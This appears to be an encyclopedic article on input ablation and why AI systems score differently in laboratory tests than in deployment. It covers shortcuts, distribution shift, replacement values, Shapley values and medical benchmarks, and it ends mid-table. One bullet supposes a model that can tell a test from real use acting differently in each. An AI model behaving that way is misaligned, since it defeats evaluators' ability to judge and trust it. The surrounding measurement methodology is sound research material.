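# Input ablation and the gap between laboratory and deployment performance of AI systems

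## What ablation is, and what laboratory and deployment results are

Input ablation is a method for finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system relies on. An experimenter removes part of the input, such as a paragraph of a prompt or a region of a photograph, keeps the model the same, and measures how performance changes. Researchers have applied it to systems that read medical images, check facts, drive cars and write code.

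Ablation is relevant to the gap between laboratory and deployment performance. Laboratory performance is how well an AI system does on prepared data or tasks, and deployment performance is how well it does with the inputs, users and consequences of real use. Many systems that do well in the laboratory do worse in deployment, while others do about as well in both. A good test score shows that something in the test was sufficient for success, but the score alone does not identify what it was. Whether the system also succeeds in deployment depends on whether the same thing is present there.

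### From brain lesions to computer programs

The reasoning is about two centuries old. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities the animals lost. Without the cerebellum they lost coordination and balance, and without the cerebrum they lost motor function and judgement, according to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* Georges Cuvier presented the first results to the French Academy of Sciences in 1822. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* traces the work to a question about the irritability of nervous tissue, though writers often describe it as a test of Gall's theory that mental faculties have their own places in the brain. Flourens's instruments were too crude for precise cuts. Small lesions produced no specific deficits, and he concluded that cognitive functions extend diffusely over the whole cerebrum.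 Experimenters who use ablation still learn only about the parts they can remove separately.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, extended the term "ablation" to computer programs in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems published in 1975. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument. Such a system combines several modules, each with its own kind of knowledge, and even its engineers may not know how much each module contributes. They can find out by removing one module and running the rest. The system must still work, in some degraded form, without that module. If it crashes, the experimenter learns little and may do better to substitute a cruder module, such as an exhaustive search in place of a more sophisticated one.

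A neural network's parts are units joined by numerical weights, and setting a unit's incoming weights to zero silences it. Meyes, Lu and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). The intact network classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. Silencing one unit in its first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing another in the same layer lowered it by 1.4. Silencing a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues also silenced units in pairs to look for redundancy, where two units hold overlapping information and one can partly make up for the loss of the other. The loss from silencing a pair exceeded the sum of the two separate losses. So a small loss after silencing a single unit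 is weak evidence that the unit contributed nothing.

### Removing a component and removing an input

"Ablation study" has since become a loose term. Hütten and colleagues find it used for tuning a model's settings, omitting modules before training, disabling weights after training, and altering input images. Researchers often use such a study to justify a new module by showing that the score drops without it.

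Researchers can ablate either a component of a system or one of its inputs. Component ablation descends directly from the lesion experiment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains the logic they share, which is that if damage to a region produces a deficit in behaviour, researchers assume that the region helps produce that behaviour. The results of component ablation therefore describe the system's internal parts, whereas input ablation leaves those parts intact and describes which information the system uses.

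*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives input ablation a formula. Let M be the model, x the full input and x̃ the part to remove. The effect of the removal is

d( M(x), M(x \ x̃) ),

where x \ x̃ is the input without that part and d is some measure of the difference between the two outputs. Suppose that a multiple-choice question about the first US president comes with the line "Hint: B". The experimenter records the model's answer, deletes the hint, and asks again. A changed answer means that the hint made a difference. Over many questions with known answers, the experimenter can compare the two scores instead of the two outputs, and the drop in the score measures how much the model's success depended on the hints.

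Input ablation has an advantage for questions about deployment because it tests the same network that the developer would ship, for example by giving it a photograph with a blank patch. Silencing a unit damages the network, and nobody intends to use the damaged version. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) lists difficulties that both methods share, including that the result can depend on what replaces the removed part and on whether the experimenter retrains the model afterwards.

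### Scores, chance and AUC

A performance score is a number that summarises how well a system did. The simplest is accuracy, the share of cases the system got right. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with a fixed scoring rule, so that different systems' scores can be compared.

A score is hard to interpret without the chance score, which is what a system would get with no useful information about the individual case. The chance score is 25% on questions with four equally likely options and 50% on yes-or-no questions with as many yeses as noes. It can be far higher when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate. In an ablation experiment, a model that still scores well above chance after losing the input that supposedly mattered must be getting information from somewhere else.

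Medical studies often report the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Most medical classifiers give each patient a risk score, and someone then chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of ill patients that the model catches against the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags. *Exploring the feasibility of olfactory brain–computer interfaces* describes the area under the curve more simply, as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the ill patient has the higher score in five of the six ill-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

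*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the AUC as a measure of discrimination, the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones, and advises checking calibration separately. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 patients given a risk of 20% are ill. The separate check matters when a model moves to a new hospital, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The AUC can stay the same while all the scores drift upward, and a threshold that worked at the old hospital will then flag far too many healthy people.

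### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but may not do so elsewhere. The usual reference, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, describes a toy demonstration with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing once the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

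At least three rules solve the original test: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. All three give the right answers on pictures made in the same way, so only pictures on which the rules give different answers can show which one the network uses. A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, as is usual in machine learning, never contains such pictures.

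Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story, from a personal communication in the early 1990s, about rats that ran a maze and seemed to distinguish fine shades of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were telling the colours apart by the smell of the paint, and the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell. In this report's terms, controlling for smell was an input ablation, and it exposed a shortcut.

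Instead of removing a cue, a related method makes it conflict with another. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this with robots that act on a verbal instruction and a camera image. In training, each task appears with an irrelevant visual cue, so the cue helps predict the task. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue that accompanied task B in training. A robot that carries out A followed the instruction, and one that attempts B followed the cue. The shortcut rate is the percentage of all these test episodes in which the robot attempts the cue's task.

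Larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in realistic questions about images and found that 15 large vision-language models, including the best at the time, frequently relied on them. Extra training on synthetic examples helped even with patterns that were new to the models, but it somewhat reduced overall performance.

### Distribution shift

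Shortcuts cause errors when the data change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two common forms. In the first, data come from a source that was absent from training, such as a new hospital or wildlife camera. In the second, the sources stay the same but their proportions change, so that a group that was rare in training becomes common.

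One of the ten datasets consists of tissue slides from five hospitals. A tumour-detection model was right on 93.2% of held-out slides from the hospitals in its training data and on 70.3% of slides from a hospital outside it. Accuracy varied by around five or six points between repeated training runs, so the 22.9-point drop is large even compared with that variation.

The shift may not have caused the whole drop. The tumour slides from the new hospital might be harder for any model, and the comparison did not control for that. Koh and colleagues explain the difficulty with pictures of wheat fields, where the task is to find the individual heads of wheat. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to pick apart, so a model trained on European fields might do badly on North American ones even if nothing were wrong with its training. To control for this, one can keep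 the test pictures fixed and change the training pictures. A model trained only on the original regions scored 49.6%, and one whose training also included pictures from the test regions scored 63.3% on the same kind of test data, so the difference of 13.7 points can be attributed to the shift.

A shift does not always reduce performance. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because performance dropped on them, and they left out others where it did not drop appreciably, including object recognition for driving in different locations. Because of this selection, their collection shows how large the drops can be but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

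### When a gap is well defined

Measuring a gap between laboratory and deployment performance requires the same system and the same outcome measure in both settings. A system includes its tools and configuration as well as the model's weights, so a chatbot with web search and the same chatbot without it count as different systems, as do two copies of a cancer detector with different alarm thresholds. The outcome measures must match because subtracting a hospital's survival rate from a laboratory's AUC does not give a meaningful number.

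With those two fixed, several things can still differ between the settings:

- The inputs. The clinic has another scanner, or sicker patients. This is distribution shift, and it is the only difference that *WILDS* covers.
- The users. A doctor may overrule a correct warning, and a member of the public may leave out the one symptom that matters.
- The standard of success. A program may pass every automatic test and still be something that the people responsible for the software would refuse to adopt.
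- The system's own conduct. A model that can tell a test from real use may act differently in the two.

The standard of success seems to be an exception, because changing it changes the measure. The results can still be compared if the deployment standard is also applied to the laboratory results, for instance by asking the people who would have to maintain the code to judge the programs that passed the tests. Otherwise, a lower figure in deployment may reflect a worse system or only a stricter standard.

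### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, two classifiers label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Half of the lesions are malignant in both the laboratory and the clinic, so the chance score is 50% in each. Some photographs show a pen mark on the skin beside the lesion, and real collections of medical images contain similar cues. In the laboratory collection, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images, meaning it is present when the lesion is malignant and absent when it is benign. In the clinic, staff mark lesions for various reasons, and the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 50% of images, so it does not help predict the diagnosis.

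The first classifier labels an image "malignant" whenever it contains a pen mark. The second uses a sign in the lesion itself, which is right 85% of the time in both the laboratory and deployment. The last two columns show each classifier's results after an experimenter edits the laboratory images.

| Classifier | Laboratory | Clinic | Laboratory, lesion blanked out | Laboratory, pen mark erased |
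|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pen mark | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Follows the lesion | 85% | 85% | 50% | 85% |

A hospital that chose by laboratory accuracy would buy the first classifier. It would expect 100 more correct answers per 1,000 patients than from the second, but would get 350 fewer. Choosing by laboratory AUC would lead to the same mistake, because the first classifier's AUC is 0.95 and the second's is 0.85 if each errs equally often on malignant and benign lesions.

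Blanking out the lesion in each image reveals the problem without any images from the clinic. A skin lesion classifier that is still 95% accurate after this change is relying on something else in the images. Erasing the pen mark then reduces its accuracy to chance, which shows that it was relying on the mark.

To predict the 50% in the clinic column, however, one has to know how the clinic's staff use their pens as well as what the two edits show. If they marked lesions exactly as the laboratory's doctors did, the first classifier would score 95% in the clinic too and there would be no gap, even though it would only be detecting marks that someone had already made.

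## What a removal measures: replacement, retraining and overlapping inputs

Removing nearly any input means putting something else in its place, called the replacement value. An experimenter who erases a pen mark from a photograph of a skin lesion can cover it with, for example, a black patch, a grey one, or skin copied from elsewhere in the picture, and a classifier may respond differently to each. Similarly, a program that computes a patient's risk from twelve measurements can't run on eleven, so an experimenter who removes one has to supply another number.

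### Ways to take an input away

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, put 26 existing methods into one notation. Let f be the model, x its full input, S the set of parts that the experimenter keeps, and x_S their values. Because f accepts only full inputs, the experimenter has to define a second function, F(x_S), whose output depends on the kept parts alone. There are four main ways to do it:

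- Fill the gap with a fixed value r, such as zero, a black pixel or the input's average: F(x_S) = f(x_S, r).
- Fill it with values from other cases, drawn without regard to x_S, and average the outputs: F(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], where R stands for the removed parts and E for an average.
- Fill it only with values that occur alongside x_S, and average the outputs: F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].
- Train a separate model f_S on the kept parts, so that there is no gap to fill: F(x_S) = f_S(x_S).

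Suppose the missing input is the weight of a four-year-old in a hospital where most patients are adults. Replacing it with the average would give something like 70 kg, and a value from a random patient might be 90 kg. A value drawn to fit the child's age and height would be close to 16 kg. A model retrained without weight would not take it as an input, so it would need no replacement. With language models, a sentence stating that an image is missing is also a replacement value, and it can change the answers.

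Some popular ways of removing part of an input leave some of its information behind. Blurring removes fine detail from a photograph, but Covert and colleagues point out that a large object such as a mountain remains visible. By the same reasoning, a black patch cut to the exact outline of a lesion still shows the lesion's size and shape.

With F defined, the experimenter can measure performance on any set of kept inputs:

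v(S) = −E[ loss( F(X_S), Y ) ],

where Y is the correct answer and the minus sign makes higher values better. The effect of removing input i from the full set D is v(D) − v(D without i), which is the rise in the average loss. With accuracy in place of the loss, it is the drop in the score.

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced one version, permutation importance, in 2001. The experimenter shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient keeps their own age and height but gets another patient's weight, and records how much the loss rises. The method is popular because it works with any model and requires no retraining.

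### A worked example

Let the target be x1 + x2, where the inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The model computes x1 + x2 exactly, so it makes no errors when it has both inputs. A program with neither input that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 3.8, the variance of the target. The experimenter now removes x1.

| What happens to x1 | Output | Mean squared error |
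|---|---|---|
| Shuffled among cases | x1′ + x2, with x1′ from another case | 2 |
| Set to its mean | x2 | 1 |
| Predicted from x2 | 0.9x2 + x2 | 0.19 |
| Left out, and the model retrained | 1.9x2 | 0.19 |

After x1 is shuffled, the error in each case is x1′ − x1, the difference between two unrelated values with variance 1 each, so the mean squared error is 2. Setting x1 to its mean leaves an error of −x1, whose variance is 1. Replacing x1 with its best prediction from x2, which is 0.9x2, leaves an error with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A model retrained on x2 alone learns to multiply it by 1.9, so it makes the same errors as the original model does when 0.9x2 replaces x1.

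All four rows describe the removal of the same input from the same task, and the errors differ by a factor of more than ten. Each is the right answer to a different question:

- 2 is the error of this model if x1 arrives from the wrong case, for instance because a laboratory mixed up its samples.
- 1 is the error of this model if the instrument for x1 fails and the software fills in the average.
- 0.19 is the error that would remain if nobody could measure x1 and the developers built the best possible system without it. It also measures how much x1 adds to what x2 already reveals about the target.

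*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance per case is twice the input's squared coefficient times its variance, which gives the 2 in the example. The formula does not include the correlation between inputs, so if that correlation rose from 0.9 to 0.99, shuffling would still give 2, while retraining would give about 0.02.

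The error also depends on whether the experimenter averages before or after scoring. Permutation importance scores each shuffled case and then averages the losses. Averaging the model's outputs over many shuffles before scoring, as the formula for F prescribes, would cancel out the random values and give an error of 1. Likewise, random draws that fit x2 give an error of 0.38 when scored one by one and 0.19 when the outputs are averaged first.

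The extra error from shuffling is an example of what Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call spoofing, where a replacement value inserts false information about the case as well as deleting the true information. Setting x1 to its mean only deletes information, which raises the error by 1. Shuffling also inserts another case's value, which raises the error by 1 more. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm. Values drawn at random, independently of the case, can't do better on average, because their expected loss is an average of the losses from constants. Li and Janson tested this on internal components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must work out who receives an object. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of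 the loss with the mean and 17.7% of the loss with values from other sentences. Most of the importance measured for these components with the usual replacements was therefore an effect of the replacement.

Researchers in very different fields have to keep such questions apart. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), on detecting gamma rays, distinguishes which features a trained model relies on from how much performance would fall if a feature were unavailable, and recommends retraining for the second. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, list five senses in which an input can be irrelevant:

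- The model's output never changes with it (functional).
- It is statistically unrelated to the outcome (marginal).
- It adds nothing once the other inputs are known (conditional).
- The best achievable error is no higher without it (risk-based).
- Changing it in the world would not change the outcome (causal).

An input can be relevant in one of these senses and irrelevant in another. If x1 and x2 were perfectly correlated, x1 would be irrelevant in the conditional and risk-based senses, yet the output of the model x1 + x2 would still change whenever x1 did. An input can also matter to a model without causing the outcome the model predicts. A thermometer reading helps to predict whether a patient is ill, but lowering the reading by cooling the thermometer would not make the patient better.

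### The objection that altered inputs are unnatural

Shuffling an input produces cases that do not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how its learning algorithm extrapolates.

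Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the consequences on simulated data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten inputs. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When they trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases and measured importance by shuffling, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order, because a linear model fitted to these data is also accurate where there are no data. The exact model in the worked example is accurate there too, so its figure of 2 contains no extrapolation error. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose alternatives, such as shuffling that preserves the relations among the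 inputs.

The best-known figures on images come from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). A standard image classifier, ResNet-50, was right on 76.68% of intact photographs from the ImageNet collection. Replacing a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% on average over five training runs. The remaining tenth of the pixels contained enough information for that, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from testing it on a kind of picture it had not been trained on.

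Hooker and colleagues used this result to build a procedure called remove-and-retrain, which tests tools meant to identify the important pixels in an image. The experimenter removes the pixels that a tool ranks highest, retrains the network and checks how far accuracy falls. Many popular tools did no better than a random choice of pixels.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined the errors ResNet-50 made as they blacked out patches of photographs. It increasingly labelled them "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its labels had little to do with the original picture. They named this effect missingness bias. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a set, largely avoided the bias because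 the experimenters could drop patches instead of blacking them out. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias.

The problem persists in medical models. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" after the researchers masked parts of the scan that did not contain the tumour. Of the remedies they compared, more plausible replacement values had inconsistent effects, and a model's built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse. A simple linear correction to the model's outputs often did as well as retraining or better. Their measure of bias compares how often a model gives each diagnosis before and after masking, so a model could score perfectly by giving the same number of tumour diagnoses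 as before, but to the wrong patients. The correction also raised accuracy, which they checked separately.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Retraining gets rid of the unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different model, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their procedure. A hospital that wants to know what its own classifier relies on gets only indirect evidence from a retrained one. Remove-and-retrain scores also have a persistent bias towards blurry maps of the important pixels, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023).

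Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an experimenter should draw replacement values without regard to the other inputs. They rely on the theory of causality, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. An experimenter who edits an input is setting it. If a model outputs x2 and ignores x1, and the experimenter replaces x2 with a prediction from x1, the output will follow x1, and x1 will appear to influence a model that never uses it.

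Covert and colleagues disagree with Janzing and colleagues. They argue that only replacement values that fit the remaining inputs are consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and that using these values measures the information each input carries. The two groups differ mostly because Janzing and colleagues want to know what the model's formula responds to, while Covert and colleagues want to know what the inputs reveal about the answer.

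The best replacement value for predicting deployment performance is usually the one the system will receive in deployment. If a car's camera fails by sending black frames, developers should test with black frames, even if these are very unlike the training data. The fall to 0.5% accuracy would then be a real danger. If developers plan to sell a version of the car without that camera, they should retrain the model without its input.

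### How far ablation and retraining can differ

*Beyond receptive fields*, the 2026 study that listed difficulties common to component and input ablation, also measured how much the choice matters. Its network labeled each position in a DNA sequence with the population it came from, using a stack of blocks that let each position use information from more distant positions. The experiment was a component ablation that removed the long-range blocks.

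On simulated genomes, deleting the blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy by 35.1 percentage points. A network trained without them from the start was only 4.2 points less accurate than the full one, so the drop from ablation was 8.3 times as large. On real human sequences, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

The cause was a second route for the same information, through the network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the network's internal numbers using statistics from the whole sequence, which gives every position a rough summary of the rest. Each long-range block contained such layers, so deleting the blocks also removed part of that route. A network trained without the blocks got the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. When the experiment normalised each position separately, or not at all, the performance losses from ablating the blocks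 and from retraining without them differed by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

The choice of method could even change a trend. One can express a result as retention above chance:

(score after removal − chance score) / (full score − chance score).

A retention of 1 means that the removal did not reduce performance, and 0 means that performance fell to chance. After a smaller cut, retention measured by ablation fell from 0.79 on the easiest version of the task to 0.28 on the hardest, while retention measured with retraining fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. Judged by ablation alone, harder tasks would seem to depend much more on the long-range blocks. The study used three training runs per condition and recommends treating the ablation-based retention only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It recommends retraining where the removed part contains such a hidden route and retraining is practical, but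 not in general.

The same mechanism applies to inputs as well as components. In the worked example, shuffling x1 raises the error by 2 and retraining without it raises the error by 0.19, a ratio of 10.5, because x2 contains most of the information in x1 and only the retrained model uses x2 to recover it.

### Overlapping inputs

Inputs can hold overlapping information, just as units in a network can, so removing only one of them may barely reduce performance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate with either or both of two cues, and 50% accurate with neither. Someone who removed one cue at a time would see no drop in accuracy and might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

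Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, are a common way of dividing up the credit. One adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each improves the score on arrival, and averages over all the orders in which they could arrive:

φ_i = average over all orders of [ v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i) ].

Two cues can be added in two orders. In either order, the first cue raises the score from 50% to 90% and the second adds nothing, so each cue is credited with the average, (40 + 0)/2 = 20 points. The credits always add up to the total improvement, here 40 points.

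But no removal in this example costs 20 points. A single Shapley value does not predict what will happen if an input disappears, and the same values can describe opposite situations:

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both cues | 90% | 90% |
| Score with one cue | 90% | 50% |
| Score with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of removing one cue | 0 points | 40 points |
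| Shapley value of each cue | 20 points | 20 points |

Losing a sensor would not harm a system in the left-hand column but would cause one in the right-hand column to fail. Shapley values also shrink when inputs are duplicated. Adding a third cue that is enough on its own would reduce each cue's value to 13.3 points, though the system would depend on the shared information as much as before. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the inputs, or over a million scores for 20 inputs, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample of subsets.

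Inputs often overlap in real data. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, to detect attacks on networks of internet-connected devices. A feature called Number ranked highly on the model's built-in importance score, but retraining on the same five million records without it lowered F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, only from 0.985597 to 0.985574.

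In medicine, some inputs are calculated from others. Doctors estimate liver scarring with FIB-4, a score computed from a patient's age, platelet count and two liver enzymes, AST and ALT. *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (2026) gave a pretrained tabular model all five numbers and removed them one at a time. As expected, removing FIB-4 did not reduce performance, since the model still had the four values used to calculate it. Removing the platelet count did not reduce performance either. Removing AST lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.67, even though AST can be calculated from FIB-4 and the other three values. If that small drop is not noise, it shows that the remaining inputs can contain information in a form the model does not use.

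The obvious remedy is to remove overlapping inputs together, much as Meyes and colleagues silenced units in pairs, but this requires knowing which inputs overlap. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until the last member of a redundant group is gone, so they remove more and more pixels and look for the point at which accuracy drops.

### Checking that the information is gone

A small drop in performance can mean either that the model did not need the information or that the information was still available. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how easily researchers overlook the second explanation when they study the inside of neural networks. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe's weights define a direction in that activity, which the researchers then delete to see whether the network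 can still do its task.

Jiang added the step of training a new probe after the deletion. In one network, the probes predicted whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd number of ones. The original probe had an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one 0.988. In another network, which tracked how deeply brackets were nested, both probes had perfect accuracy. The deletion had not removed the information from either network.

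Suppose, for example, that a network stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

For a stricter test, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe, deleted its direction and trained another, until new probes did no better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions had been deleted. On the odd-or-even task and one about the order of operations, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 3.9%, so the number of directions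 deleted does not by itself explain the loss. In the tenth combination the loss was 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points over four training runs, which is too variable to support a firm conclusion.

The stricter test also has limits. The deletions often reached the cap before the information was gone. The probes detect only information that a linear rule can extract, so more complicated traces could survive.

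An experimenter can apply the same check to inputs by training a simple model to predict the removed input from the remaining ones. In the worked example, x2 explains 81% of the variance in x1, so a small drop in performance after removing x1 and retraining would be very weak evidence about whether x1 contains useful information.

### What suffices and what the model used

If a model still succeeds after some inputs are removed, the remaining inputs are sufficient for success, but the model may not have been using them when all the inputs were present. This is the most important limit on what a removal can establish.

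Two hypothetical classifiers have access to cues A and B, each of which gives the right answer 90% of the time in the laboratory. One follows A and uses B only if A is missing. The other does the reverse.

| Test | Follows A first | Follows B first |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues present | 90% | 90% |
| A removed | 90% | 90% |
| B removed | 90% | 90% |
| Both removed | 50% | 50% |
| A present but reversed | 10% | 90% |
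| A present but unrelated to the answer | 50% | 90% |

The first four rows cover every possible removal, and the two classifiers score the same on all of them, so their Shapley values are also the same. The classifiers differ only when A is present and wrong, which happens in deployment if A is a shortcut. To tell them apart before deployment, an experimenter has to make the cues disagree, as in the robot experiment that paired the instruction for one task with the visual cue for another.

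Removing inputs exposed the shortcut in the invented example of the two lesion classifiers only because each classifier used a single cue and had no fallback. A large neural network may well have other cues to fall back on.

Measurements inside a language model confirm that different tests identify different components. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, traced individual word predictions in a small model. For one prediction, 53 components supplied 90% of the net push towards the chosen word, and removing 13 of them was enough to change the answer. With all other components at that position set to zero, 8 were enough to produce the original answer. Eight random components were not enough in any of 115 predictions. "The components behind this prediction" could reasonably mean any of these three sets.

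A model's success after an input is removed is better evidence than its failure. A model may fail because it lost information it needed or because the replacement value confused it, as when black patches led a model to classify photographs as crossword puzzles. Such confusion can hardly explain a score well above chance, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies mostly to drops in performance. A high score can still mislead if the replacement revealed part of the answer.

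### Telling a real drop from chance

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly with a paragraph of background and 780 without it. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could easily account for it. But because the questions are the same, the experimenter can compare the answers one by one. Suppose 25 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the paragraph made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. If instead 120 answers got worse and 100 got better, the net loss would still be 20, but a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. A paired comparison therefore needs the number of changes in each direction as well as the two totals.

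A difference of zero also needs a margin of error. If 6 of 1,000 answers get worse and 6 get better, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 points either way, which is good evidence that the removal had little overall effect. With 50 questions and two changes in each direction, the interval is roughly 8 points either way, so a serious loss could go unnoticed.

Even when the questions are paired, randomness in the procedure can affect the result. Shuffles differ by chance, and many language models give different answers to the same prompt, so shuffles and prompts both need to be repeated. Retraining adds another source of variation, because two networks trained on the same data can differ in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition. *Beyond receptive fields* used three and paired them, so that the networks with and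 without the long-range blocks had the same data and random seed. Even so, its estimates from ablation varied 6.7 times as much between runs as those from retraining. Oskin trained the same model eight times, and three runs failed to reach normal quality. With only one run per condition, such a failure could be mistaken for the effect of a removal.

An experimenter who removes many inputs one at a time is likely to find some effects by chance. With 20 inputs that do nothing and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Sture Holm published a less strict correction in 1979. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the input has no effect. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest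 to largest and compares each with its own threshold, stopping at the first one that exceeds it. With four tests, the thresholds are 5%/4, 5%/3, 5%/2 and 5%. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the experimenter accepts the first two effects as real under Holm's method, but only the first under Bonferroni's.

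## Removing a whole input: images, text and cameras

A partial-input test, the crudest form of input ablation, withholds an entire input that the task should require. For example, an experimenter gives a model questions about photographs without the photographs, or gives a driving program a recorded journey without the camera images, and compares the score with chance. If the model scores well above chance, and also relies on the remaining inputs when it has all of them, its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it will perform on real scans or real roads.

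### Early tests on sentences and photographs

In language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, so it should need the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on about 67% of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, while always giving the most common answer would be right on about 34%. The people who wrote the hypotheses had been given a premise and asked for one true sentence, one possibly true sentence and one false one, and many made the false one by adding a negation. Words such as "nobody" and "never" therefore predicted a contradiction whatever the premise was. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky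 and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on ten collections and did better than always giving the most common answer on several of them.

Questions about photographs had a similar problem. When Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) introduced the visual question answering benchmark *VQA*, their best model scored about 58% with the pictures, and a version that read only the questions scored about 50%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a". The question writers could see the picture, and people seldom ask about an object that isn't there. Goyal and colleagues therefore paired each question with a second, similar picture that changed the answer.

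### Medical questions without the images

Researchers at Microsoft repeated the experiment on much stronger models. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

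| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
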